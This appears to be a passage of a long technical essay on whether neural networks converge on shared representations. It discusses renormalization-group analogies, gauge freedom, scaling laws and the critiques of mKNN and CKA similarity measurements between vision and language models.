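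*Reality and Practice* accepts that models converge but rejects the Platonic description of that convergence. It argues that the similarity tables Huh and colleagues compare don't require an ideal reality behind them. Drawing on Wittgenstein, it describes categories as useful groupings that come from human practice, and the shared geometry as a snapshot of that practice, which keeps changing. If so, models trained on text from different centuries should converge less than models trained on text from the same century.

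*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* gives the example of dragons, which don't exist. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" still have similar neighbors in their respective models, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of snakes and monsters. Huh and colleagues could answer that drawing or writing about a dragon is also an event in the world, with its own statistics. That seems fair, but they would then be conceding much of the relational reading, because the shared structure would include human habits as well as nature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects theorems like the one by Roeder and colleagues to structural realism, the philosophical position that science gives us knowledge of the structure of the world but not of the things that have it.

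### Predictions for representations

Quantities in physics can be invariant, conventional but translatable, or artifacts. The table below applies this classification to two models. "Derived" means a theorem supports the prediction under the stated conditions, and "analogy" means only the resemblance to physics supports it.

| Feature of the two models | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What a linear readout can recover from the last layer | agree | derived, for equal predictions and enough labels |
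| The subspace that a linear autoencoder keeps | agree | derived, for large samples |
| Order of distances under two contrastive goals | agree | derived in an idealized world, contradicted in trained networks |
| Everyday concepts such as "dog", across very different designs | agree | analogy with universality |
| Vectors in the last layer | agree after an invertible linear map | derived, for equal predictions and enough labels |
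| Vectors in an inner layer | agree approximately after a rotation and a shift | derived, if later layers hardly distort distances |
| Concepts that are natural latents | agree after translation | derived, for equal predictions |
| Concepts learned from different data | agree after translation | analogy with the strong coupling |
| Numbering of the neurons | vary | derived, since swapping two neurons along with their connections changes no output |
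| Relative distances without weight decay | vary | derived for linear autoencoders |
| Where one concept ends and the next begins | vary | analogy with the location of a fixed point |

The rows that matter most to someone hoping to find human concepts in a machine rest on analogy.

Translation is also less reliable here than in physics. Nobody can derive the conversion between two trained networks from definitions, so researchers have to fit the matrix to inputs that both networks have processed. The fit is evidence only if it also works on inputs they left out of the fitting.

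### Invariants that may be too thin

A critic can accept every derived row and still argue that what survives is too little to count as a concept. Yao and colleagues make a version of this point about the platonic representation hypothesis. In two dimensions, a shift and an invertible matrix can turn any three points that are not on a line into any other three such points. Likewise, if we compare two models with 4,096 coordinates on 1,024 photographs, an invertible matrix can almost always turn one model's vectors into the other's exactly, even if we shuffled the photographs for one model. Such agreement is therefore uninformative. But if we permit only changes that preserve absolute distances, models of different sizes and with different goals will almost never agree. Whether the hypothesis is true therefore depends on which changes we permit between these extremes, and its proponents have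 mostly left that choice implicit.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the related worry that alignment alone does not determine what a representation is about. In the four-event world, for example, if we exchange beach with snow and waves with skiers, every entry in the table of similarities stays the same, so we cannot tell from the table which vector stands for beach.

Larger worlds are less symmetric, so the relations alone carry some information. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched photographs to captions using only the geometry within each model. On average, the correct match ranked behind 15 percent of the candidates, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For a model trained on pairs of photographs and captions, the figure was 0.06 percent.

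The best answer to the critic is probably to test readouts on new inputs. Suppose we fit a linear readout on a few hundred photographs and it then picks out the dogs among thousands of new ones. This result holds in every gauge, and it isn't trivial, because a readout fitted to random labels would fail on the new photographs. Being able to pick out dogs in new photographs is also fairly close to what people mean by having the concept of a dog.

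However, a readout that identifies dogs doesn't determine whether the model represents dogs as more similar to wolves or to cats, which can depend on the gauge. It also doesn't show that "dog" has any special status in the model. The same vectors may support equally good readouts for "dog or teapot" and many other groupings that nobody would call a concept, and no choice of V favors one of these groupings over the rest.

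## Whether learning has anything like a fixed point

Water and magnets share critical exponents because repeated coarse-graining takes both to the same fixed point. The comparison with learning is encouraging, but it gives us a reason to expect differently built networks to form the same concepts only if learning has a similar mechanism.

The mechanism in physics depends on five conditions: one rule applied repeatedly, local interactions, a length scale that determines which details are removed first, a change of units after each step, and a system near its critical point.

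### Looking for a scale

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using the renormalization group to study the internals of networks. They want to guarantee that any change to the details left out of a coarse description of a network shifts a chosen behavior by at most a known amount. Existing tools can't give this guarantee, which would limit how far a dangerous behavior could hide in features that look like noise.

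They are cautious about the analogy itself. They do not expect a single canonical scheme for what networks do, and they list several candidate scales:

| Candidate scale | Fine end | Coarse end |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | early layers | late layers |
| Noise level in a diffusion model | texture and edges | overall composition |
| Context length | grammar and single words | topic, speaker, mood |
| Spectrum of the activations or kernel | patterns with little variance | patterns with a lot of variance |

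These scales need not agree. A speaker's identity persists through a whole text, so it is coarse-grained by context length, but it might explain little of the variance in the activations, so it would be fine-grained by that measure. Researchers' tools add other scales, such as the size of a sparse autoencoder. In a small autoencoder, one feature may stand for scientists in general, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing.

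Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, most closely resemble physical coarse-graining. Noise is added by applying one rule repeatedly, which erases fine texture before overall composition. But this rule acts on individual images, whereas a renormalization step acts on the couplings of a theory. If we keep adding noise, every collection of images ends up as the same featureless static, which is a trivial fixed point.

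Depth satisfies the first condition only before training. In a wide network with random weights and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, two perpendicular inputs become more similar with each layer. The cosine of the angle between their representations is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1. The network therefore has a fixed point, where the representations of all inputs point in the same direction. Training gives each layer different weights, so the layers no longer all apply the same rule.

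Locality is also unclear. Neighboring pixels or words are close in one sense, but a language model's attention mechanism connects distant words directly. Everything in a network is dimensionless, and Greenspan and colleagues write that the principles for a step corresponding to the change of units are unknown. They see no fundamental reason why networks should have fixed points, and they expect that endless coarse-graining would leave only noise. They propose stopping at the scale where one measures the behavior of interest. The guarantee they want doesn't depend on universality, so their agenda could succeed even if learning has no interesting fixed point.

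### A flow for very wide networks

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, worked out an actual flow for a restricted class of networks. They start with an infinitely wide network and write its output as a sum of fixed patterns, or modes, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The network's design and the data determine a strength λ_k for each mode, which for many real datasets falls roughly as k^(−1−α). After training on P examples, the network has learned a fraction

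λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of mode k, where κ is the amount of noise in training. A mode ten times stronger than κ/P is 91 percent learned, and a mode ten times weaker is 9 percent learned. More data moves the boundary to weaker modes. With α = 0.2, ten times as much data lets the network learn about 6.8 times as many.

The high-numbered modes correspond to fine detail. Peraza Coppola and colleagues average over them, starting with the highest, and stretch the numbering after each step so that the remaining modes fill the original range. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) had already averaged out the modes a network can't learn, but without the stretching step needed to tell whether a coupling grows or shrinks.

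The interactions between modes in a finite network grow under coarse-graining. But the flow stops at the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes, and with more data it stops sooner, so the interactions grow less. Networks with different interactions therefore become more alike as the data increase, and their learning curves approach that of the infinitely wide network. This is a form of universality, with the infinitely wide network as the fixed point.

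This is the wrong fixed point for a theory of concepts, though. The networks that become alike in this limit hardly change their internal features during training, so they have no learned representations to compare. Greenspan and colleagues describe the corresponding limit of ordinary training as close to linear regression on a fixed set of features.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues looked for a counterpart to the Ising model's nontrivial fixed point and found none of the usual kind. The interactions they study are not local, so the flow equations themselves change during coarse-graining, and couplings that stay constant at one stage will generally change at the next.

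### Letting information theory choose the rule

In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel proposed a way to choose a block-spin rule without relying on physical intuition. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and explains why it works. V is a block of spins, and E is everything beyond a buffer zone around it. The best block variable H of a given size is the one that carries the most information about E. The buffer removes short-range correlations, so only information that matters far away counts.

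*Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (2018) adds an argument for this choice. If H retains all the information about E and the original interactions have a finite range, coarse-graining doesn't lengthen that range. A block spin with only two values can rarely retain all of that information, but the result suggests why a good rule might keep the new couplings manageable.

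Gordon and colleagues relate the method to the information bottleneck, a general theory of compression. It looks for the H that minimizes

I(V; H) − s I(H; E),

where I is the number of bits that one variable reveals about the other, and s sets how much information about E is worth. If s is small, the best H ignores the block entirely. Above a threshold H begins to track one feature of the block, and above later thresholds it tracks more.

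At a critical point, the correlations of an operator fall off with distance as r^(−2Δ), where Δ is its scaling dimension. In the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for the spin and 1 for the local energy. The exponent y is 2 − Δ, so the operator with the lowest dimension is also the most relevant one. Gordon and colleagues study a magnet on a long cylinder of circumference L, where a buffer of length B weakens an operator's signal by a factor of e^(−2πΔB/L):

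| Buffer length | Spin signal left | Energy signal left |
|---|---|---|
| L/2 | 0.68 | 0.043 |
| L | 0.46 | 0.0019 |
| 2L | 0.21 | 0.0000035 |

They prove that, with a thick buffer, the optimal H depends on the block only through the operator that decays most slowly. They also solve the compression problem numerically for a critical Ising model on a cylinder three spins around. Below the predicted threshold the best H was random, and above it H followed the magnetization at the block's edge.

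If two learners compress the same block of a critical magnet with the same thick buffer, and both find the optimum under strong compression, they will keep the same quantity, however they are built. They may give it opposite signs, and if they use different values of s, one will track the magnetization more closely than the other. This is probably the clearest case in which an objective forces two learners to share a concept.

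But the learners must have the same objective. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) points out that someone has to specify the relevance variable, here E, before compression starts. Instead of choosing a blocking rule, the user of the method chooses what to predict, and critics of convergence emphasize that choice.

Ties are also possible. In a magnet whose spins can point anywhere in a plane, two components of the magnetization fade equally slowly, so two learners that can each keep only one bit may pick different axes. Gordon and colleagues find that the optimal rule respects the system's symmetry only if H has enough possible values.

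Away from a critical point, the same algebra should still favor the slowest-fading pattern, as long as interactions are short-ranged and one pattern clearly outlasts the rest. That pattern no longer has a scaling dimension, and it may differ between substances. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for text or photographs. Language models are also trained mostly to predict the next word, which depends heavily on nearby details.

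### When training comes to rest

"Fixed point" can also mean a state in which training stops changing the network. A fixed point of this kind involves no coarse-graining, but it could still lead different networks to learn the same concepts.

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, study how the representations of two inputs move during training. They assume that the network is flexible enough for training to adjust it like an arbitrary smooth function. The design then matters only through two learning speeds, 1/τ_h for the part of the network before the chosen layer and 1/τ_y for the part after it. If the starting weights are small, the squared distance between the two representations settles at

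√(τ_y/τ_h) × (distance between the inputs) × (distance between the target outputs).

The first factor varies from network to network, but it cancels when we compare two pairs of inputs under the same speeds, much as the substance-specific factors cancel in a ratio of amplitudes. For example, if two pairs of inputs are equally far apart but one pair's targets are four times as far apart, that pair's representations will end up twice as far apart. The representations of inputs with the same target merge. With large starting weights, the final distance depends on the random start instead.

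After fitting the two speeds, van Rossem and Saxe reproduced the course of training in a range of deep networks learning only two inputs. On a task with four inputs and two possible targets, a 20-layer network merged both pairs of inputs that shared a target, as predicted, but a two-layer network merged only one. On handwritten digits, the predicted and actual distances correlated at 0.70, or at 0.51 without pairs showing the same digit. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend their theory to larger datasets. In their theory, networks agree partly because they have the same targets, so networks with different targets should arrange the same inputs differently.

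*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) offers a broader explanation: training is irreversible, so it erases information about the starting weights. Two six-layer networks trained separately on differently transformed images of digits developed perfectly aligned representations for every pair of layers. This resembles the way irrelevant couplings die out, with training time in place of length. The paper also proves that weight decay destroys the agreement, whereas weight decay produced it in the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues. The results probably differ because Shi's networks all saw the same data, while these saw different versions of it.

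### World models with nothing left to merge

In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks what two learners must have in common if they make nearly the same predictions. The paper represents a learner's picture of the world as a transducer, a machine with hidden states that receives actions and produces observations with certain probabilities. Merging states that behave alike is a kind of coarse-graining, and a machine with nothing left to merge is a fixed point. However, exact merging loses no predictions and involves no change of scale.

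Different ordinary transducers with the same behavior can end up at different fixed points. Cifuentes proves that for one simple behavior they have no common reduced form, even approximately. Linear transducers have vectors as states and may use negative numbers where ordinary transducers have probabilities. Every behavior that a finite number of coordinates can describe, however, has a smallest linear transducer, unique up to an invertible linear map. The gauge theorems leave the same freedom in a network's last layer.

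Cifuentes's new result is that this uniqueness survives small errors. If two behaviors differ by at most a small enough ε, the smallest linear transducer of one maps onto that of the other with an error of at most 2Γε, where the constant Γ depends on the behavior. Suppose every day is sunny or rainy and tomorrow's weather matches today's with probability p. With the simplest choice of test sequences, Γ is 3/(p − ½). This is 7.5 if p is 0.9 but 300 if p is 0.51, so the guarantee is weak for faint regularities.

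In a predictive transducer, the hidden state holds no information about the future beyond what the visible history provides. The smallest predictive transducer for a given behavior is unique, and its states are the ones Shalizi and Moore proposed as macrostates. But a small change in the behavior can change this transducer a lot. Cifuentes constructs pairs of behaviors whose difference shrinks toward zero while their smallest predictive transducers stay far apart, because the two behaviors still differ greatly after a history that almost never occurs. If networks work like this, two models with nearly equal predictions could still have quite different concepts for rare situations.

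Stability returns if we require the predictions to be close after every possible history, however unlikely. This requirement is severe. The two systems in Cifuentes's example meet it, but they have identical dynamics and differ only in their starting probabilities. If one model gave a coin a 50 percent chance of heads and another gave it 51 percent, they would fail, because the difference adds up over many tosses until the models are easy to tell apart.

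The theorems also assume that networks contain transducers, and the theorem for linear transducers covers only the smallest. It isn't obvious that a large network would use the smallest one available. Experiments have found predictive states inside standard language models, but Cifuentes knows of none that found a linear transducer, and suggests training networks on data from a known linear transducer to see whether it appears in them.

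### Shared scaling exponents

As networks grow, their prediction error, or loss, falls as a power of model size, data or computation. The exponents of these power laws resemble critical exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that they define a universality class, and that design and data change only the coefficients. In its account, the loss falls as the inverse one-third power of model size and the inverse one-sixth power of computation. Halving the part of the loss that can still shrink would then take 8 times as many parameters, or 64 times as much computation.

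Other work indicates that the data affect the exponents. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict how the loss falls with the amount of data from how fast correlations between words in a text collection fade with distance and how fast the next word becomes more predictable as the context grows. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and matched two types of language model on two text collections. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on increasingly simplified versions of language and saw the exponents change steadily.

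These findings are partly compatible, since Cagnetta and colleagues vary the amount of data, while the one-third power concerns model size. Exponents in physics also depend on the dimension of space and on symmetry, and exponents in learning might similarly depend on the statistics of the data. But a universality class would then include only networks that learn from statistically similar data.

*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports something closer to the single scaling curve that all substances in a class follow. When computation and loss were rescaled to equal 1 at the end of training, the loss curves of models of different sizes fell onto one curve. The match broke down when the training settings were not scaled properly with model size. The paper's proposed explanation combines power laws with a model of the noise in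 training and does not require a fixed point of coarse-graining.

Two models can have the same scaling exponents while learning entirely different concepts, because the exponents describe only how fast a model improves. Barkeshli and colleagues also found scaling laws in models that learned to predict random walks on graphs (points joined by lines). Two large graphs generated at random in the same way should give the same exponents, although no point in one corresponds to any particular point in the other.

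### An experiment that could show a fixed point

Peraza Coppola and colleagues ran a small test of their flow by simulating a system with 1,000 training examples and using the flow equations to calculate the settings at which a system with 500 examples should have the same errors. The second system's errors matched the first's mode by mode with those settings and were larger without them. The test confirms that the two systems lie on the same flow, but it doesn't show whether the flow has a nontrivial fixed point.

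To look for a fixed point in learned representations, a researcher would need a rule that turns a representation into a coarser one of the same kind. For a language model, the researcher could average the vectors of neighboring words in pairs, rescale the averages to the original variance, and repeat, recording statistics that don't depend on the model's gauge after each step. Near a fixed point, these statistics should stop changing and should have the same values in models of different designs. The remaining differences should shrink as b^y for a block of b words, and y should be the same for every model and every sound rule.

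The test could easily give a false positive. By the central limit theorem, averages of many nearly independent vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, whatever the vectors represent, so all models could flow to the same trivial fixed point. Measuring the variance before rescaling would detect this, because the variance halves each time the block size doubles if distant words are nearly independent. A slower decline that continued over many doublings would indicate correlations at every scale. Shuffled text would be a control, because it should always flow to the trivial fixed point.

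Even a nontrivial fixed point would support shared concepts only if its relevant directions meant the same thing in different models. The researcher could fit a readout to each relevant direction and check whether the readouts from two models respond to the same passages in new texts. If they did, and the result held for several rules, convergence would have the kind of support that universality has in physics. If the values differed from model to model, or the exponents changed with the rule, the comparison with water and magnets would be much weaker.

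## What measurements of similarity between models show

The averaging experiment is hypothetical, but researchers have compared many trained models directly, mostly vision models with language models. Between 2024 and 2026 they reached conflicting conclusions, often about the same models. Some concluded that representations converge as a whole, and others that only neighborhoods or broad categories converge. Much of the conflict arises because the studies defined agreement differently.

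### Two scores and their chance levels

The two most common scores both need m paired inputs, such as photographs and their captions. Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) compares neighbors. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k inputs closest to input i in models A and B, then

mKNN = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Suppose the models in the earlier example with dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish disagree only about which word is nearest to dog. Then mKNN with k = 1 is 3/4.

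Two unrelated models would also share some neighbors by chance. Model B's neighbors of an input are k of the m − 1 other inputs, so each of model A's neighbors has a k/(m − 1) chance of being among them. This chance is 1/3 for the four words and 10/1,023, or about 0.01, for the usual choice of k = 10 and m = 1,024.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the full tables of inner products. We first subtract the average vector from every vector in each model. If K_A and K_B are the resulting tables, then

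CKA = Σ K_A(i,j) K_B(i,j) / √[Σ K_A(i,j)² × Σ K_B(i,j)²],

where each sum runs over all entries. CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other.

Its chance level is less obvious. The diagonal of each table holds the inner product of every vector with itself, which is never negative. Shuffling the captions moves these entries along the diagonal but never off it, so they still add to the score when the pairing means nothing. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA over all shuffles as

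√(d_A d_B) / (m − 1),

where d is a model's effective dimension, the squared sum of the variances along its principal directions divided by the sum of their squares. A model that varies equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others has d = 50. With 1,024 inputs, two such models have a chance level of 0.05, while two models with d = 200 have one of 0.20. A rise in CKA from small models to large ones may therefore only mean that the large ones use more dimensions.

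### The original finding

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different designs, training goals and training images. They grouped the models by how many tasks from a standard collection each could solve, then used photographs of places to measure mKNN between the models in each group. Models in the groups that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

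"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The score for each pair of models was the average overlap between an image's nearest neighbors in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbors in the language model, taken from the pair of layers where it was highest. Language models that were better at predicting text from the web shared more neighbors with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also shared more neighbors with language models. CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, scored higher than the rest, but lost some of this advantage after further training to classify images.

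The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an mKNN of 0.135 on the same images for DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters. On average, the two models share 1.35 of an image's ten nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. This overlap is much too large to be due to chance, but still far from a shared representation.

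Huh and colleagues chose mKNN partly because CKA had shown only a weak trend. But CKA measures something closer to what their hypothesis predicts, since two models can share neighbors even if their tables of pairwise similarities differ substantially.

### Calibration against shuffled pairs

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić looked for ways larger models could score higher without being more alike. One is the effect of dimension on CKA. Another is taking the highest score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the highest score tends to be larger for the deeper models even if the scores are random.

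They corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired the images with random captions many times, repeated the whole calculation each time, including the search for the best pair of layers, and noted the threshold c that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below c. A perfect score stays at 1.

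They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, on the same 1,024 images. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global score, computed after rotating one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. Comparisons of video models with language models showed a similar contrast, although small video models aligned poorly with language models of every size.

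Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to short distances, and found no alignment after calibration. The models tended to place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighborhoods. They said they had found little evidence for global convergence, which they distinguished from evidence against it.

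### How calibration can reverse a trend

The calibration is a sound test of whether two models are more alike than chance. It is less suitable for comparing models of different sizes, because the layer with the highest chance level largely determines the threshold, but a different layer may have produced the highest score. Suppose the best-matching layer has a chance level of 0.05 and another layer, with many more dimensions, has one of 0.30. The calibration then subtracts roughly 0.30 from the best-matching layer's score, though only 0.05 of that score was due to chance.

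A larger model can therefore match a vision model better and still come out worse:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Threshold from shuffling | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated CKA | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Shi and colleagues found this effect in real models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over 17 vision models:

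| Family of language models | Parameters (billions) | Trend before calibration | Trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in the Pythia family, where CKA grew faster than the threshold. For the last three families, Shi and colleagues had forecast the thresholds from each model's features before computing any score with the new models. Together with the uncalibrated scores, the forecasts implied which of two Pythia comparisons would score higher after calibration for 352 of 357 pairs, and all 352 were correct. Shi and colleagues had also wrongly predicted that Pythia would lose much of its trend.

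The LLaMA-1 reversal is weak evidence about LLaMA-1 itself, because the comparison included only three sizes. Three sizes can come in six orders, so a perfect trend in a given direction would appear by chance one time in six. But the reversal is good evidence about the calibration, because the representations were identical before and after. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at mid depth or at the end of the network, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend in any family. Their results support their conclusion that global convergence remains an open question.

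They also found a problem that affects mKNN. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations and then scale every vector to length one. At mid depth in the BLOOMZ family, this gives trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Scaling without clipping gives −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers one family at one depth, and there may be good reasons to clip, since a few huge activations can dominate a distance. Still, a claim about how models represent the world shouldn't rest on a trend whose sign depends on how outliers are treated.

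### What happens with millions of images

With only 1,024 images from all over Wikipedia, an image's ten nearest neighbors may have little in common with it. Two models can agree on them simply because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 images as queries and added up to 15 million other images with captions as possible neighbors:

| Neighbors compared | mKNN, 1,024 images | mKNN, 15 million images |
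|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Each model found better neighbors in the larger collection, but the two models found different ones. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might pick another car in the same pose, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car. A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million images, but two models with the same representation would agree no matter how many images we added.

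When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1 percent of the images as the collection grew, mKNN stayed about the same. The original measurement used 10 neighbors out of 1,024 images, which is also about 1 percent, so it measured coarse similarity. The "local" neighborhoods that survived calibration are also coarse.

Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, since a fixed k covers shorter distances in a larger collection. They measured how fast mKNN falls, using between 256 and 16,384 photographs of everyday scenes. With ten times as many photographs and k fixed, the typical slopes they found imply the following:

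| Models compared | Share of mKNN that remains |
|---|---|
| Two language models that differ only in their random start | 98% |
| Two vision models | 62% |
| A vision model and a language model | 27% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | 10% |

The reply is correct, but vision and language models do still disagree about fine distinctions. All these pairs went through the same change of scale, and the vision–language pairs lost far more than the others. Koepke and colleagues saw the same contrast in their controls, where overlap between two models of the same kind at most halved, while overlap between models of different kinds fell by a factor of 50.

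But part of the fall can come from how the score handles data. Koepke and colleagues started with one image per caption and added more, up to 12. The mKNN at k = 10 dropped from 0.119 to 0.012, while CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. An image's ten nearest neighbors were now mostly other images for the same caption, which had no counterpart in the language model. This drop reflects the number of images per caption, not a change in how the models organize the world.

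### Whether the trend continues in newer models

Huh and colleagues predicted that better language models would keep getting closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues checked this with 55 language models on the original 1,024 images. For each of six tests, they fitted a line relating test score to overlap with the vision model DINOv2 in the 19 models from the original study, then used it to predict the overlap of 36 newer models. For tests of science, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, the line did worse than guessing the newer models' average overlap. The newer models scored better on the tests, but their overlap had leveled off. For the two tests closer to plain text prediction, the line still had some predictive value. With CKA or another global score instead of mKNN, the line failed on all six tests.

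One possible reason is that the vision model stayed fixed, which may limit how similar a language model can become to it. Larger versions of DINOv2 gave the same result, but Koepke and colleagues did not test what happens when both kinds of model improve together.

The captions are another possible reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several collections of captioned images. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, the correlation between mKNN and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.46. With long, careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, and calibration didn't change it. It was still 0.59 after a language model summarized those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than length. Scores on a science test correlated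 with mKNN even more strongly, at 0.73. Mathematics scores did not correlate significantly with mKNN, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with what is in a photograph.

Both results can be true, because the two groups tested different things. Koepke and colleagues tested whether the newest models follow the earlier trend line. Herbst and colleagues calculated one correlation over a range of models that starts with the old BLOOMZ family. If overlap rises at first and then levels off, the overall correlation will be positive even though the newest models fall below the earlier line. The better captions probably strengthen the trend, but a correlation of 0.66 doesn't show that it continues at the top of the range. The strongest commercial models are missing from all of these comparisons because outsiders can't read their activations.

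### Shared links and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local score that ignores distances with global scores that depend on them. Their result could therefore reflect the difference between local and global structure, or the difference between which items are neighbours and how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) set out to separate these two explanations.

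They needed a global score that ignores the sizes of distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of m − 1 links that connects all m inputs. The tree depends only on the order of the distances, so applying any increasing function to them leaves it unchanged. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For unrelated models it would be about 2/m, or 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

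To bring distances back in, they gave each shared link or neighbor a weight

exp(−|ln(D_A/D_B)| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models, each divided by a typical long distance in that model. The parameter τ sets how much disagreement the score tolerates:

| Difference in length | τ = 1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.37 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.00007 | almost 0 |

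Without the weights, both neighbor overlap and tree overlap remained after calibration and generally rose with model size. Smaller values of τ lowered both scores and flattened their trends. Comparisons between video and language models showed the same pattern. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations, including global ones, but much less on distances.

The result on distances is believable, though the stricter settings exaggerate it. At τ = 0.01, a shared link whose length differs by 10 percent adds almost nothing to the score, so part of the loss comes from how the score is defined.

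The claim about global relations is weaker, because a minimum spanning tree contains a lot of local information. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. If one of these links were missing, adding it would create a loop. We could then remove the loop's other link at that input, which is longer, and get a tree shorter than the minimum, which is impossible.

Shi and colleagues measured how much this matters in 136 pairs of vision and language models. Links to nearest neighbors made up about 88 percent of the links that the two trees shared, which was to be expected because they also make up about 85 percent of each tree. Only the remaining links, which connect separate clusters, are global. In at least 93 percent of the pairs, the two models shared more of these links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the overlap grows with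 model size. Vision and language models therefore share some global relations, but most of the trend that You and colleagues report may be the familiar nearest-neighbor trend.

### An order among the criteria

Shi and colleagues explain the conflicting conclusions by ranking the criteria according to how much they demand. If two models agree exactly on one row of this table, they also agree on every row below it:

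| What has to match exactly | Related score or claim |
|---|---|
| All distances | the idealized learners of Huh and colleagues |
| All distances, apart from a common factor | CKA |
| The order of all distances | rank correlation of distances |
| For each input, the order of all other inputs by distance | |
| For each input, its k nearest neighbors | mKNN |

The spanning tree is on a separate branch below the third row. The order of all distances determines the tree, but the tree can't be derived from the neighbor sets, or the neighbor sets from the tree.

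Huh and colleagues make a claim about the first row but support it with evidence from the last row. This explains how Gröger and colleagues could accept most of the measurements from Huh's group and still reject the group's conclusion.

The ranking holds strictly only when models agree exactly. Real models agree approximately, so a loose version of a strong criterion can be easier to meet than a strict version of a weak one. The chance level of CKA is an extreme example. If two unrelated models both have the largest possible effective dimension, m − 1, their CKA is 1, while their mKNN is still k/(m − 1).

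Vision and language models differ in how they order distances, not only in how steeply distance grows, so a difference in steepness alone can't explain the low CKA scores. If the models agreed on the order and differed only in steepness, as two contrastive learners do in the idealized theorem of Shi and colleagues, mKNN would be high and CKA low, which would reconcile the studies. Shi and colleagues tested this in the same 136 pairs by looking for an increasing function that turns one model's squared distances into the other's. In the typical pair, the best such function explained at most about a tenth of a percent of the mismatch beyond what a straight line explained.

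### What stands after these studies

Separately trained vision and language models have a good deal in common. With accurate captions, Herbst and colleagues found an mKNN above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Some pairs scored higher than CLIP's image and text encoders, which were trained together on images and captions. Most of the agreement lies in about 100 of the language model's several thousand dimensions and appears in the later layers.

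The claim that this agreement grows with capability is also well supported for older models and coarse neighborhoods. Otherwise, whether it holds depends on the captions and on how one tests capability. The preprocessing result for BLOOMZ is a reason for some caution even about the trend in older models.

The evidence doesn't support convergence to one representation. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with captions that ran to 1,000 words or more. They measured similarity with CKA and with the rank correlation between the two models' distances, then divided each score by the score between two vision models. Vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the vision models' score in CKA but only 51 to 58 percent in rank correlation. Longer captions stopped raising the scores somewhere between 100 and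 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't fully explain the gap.

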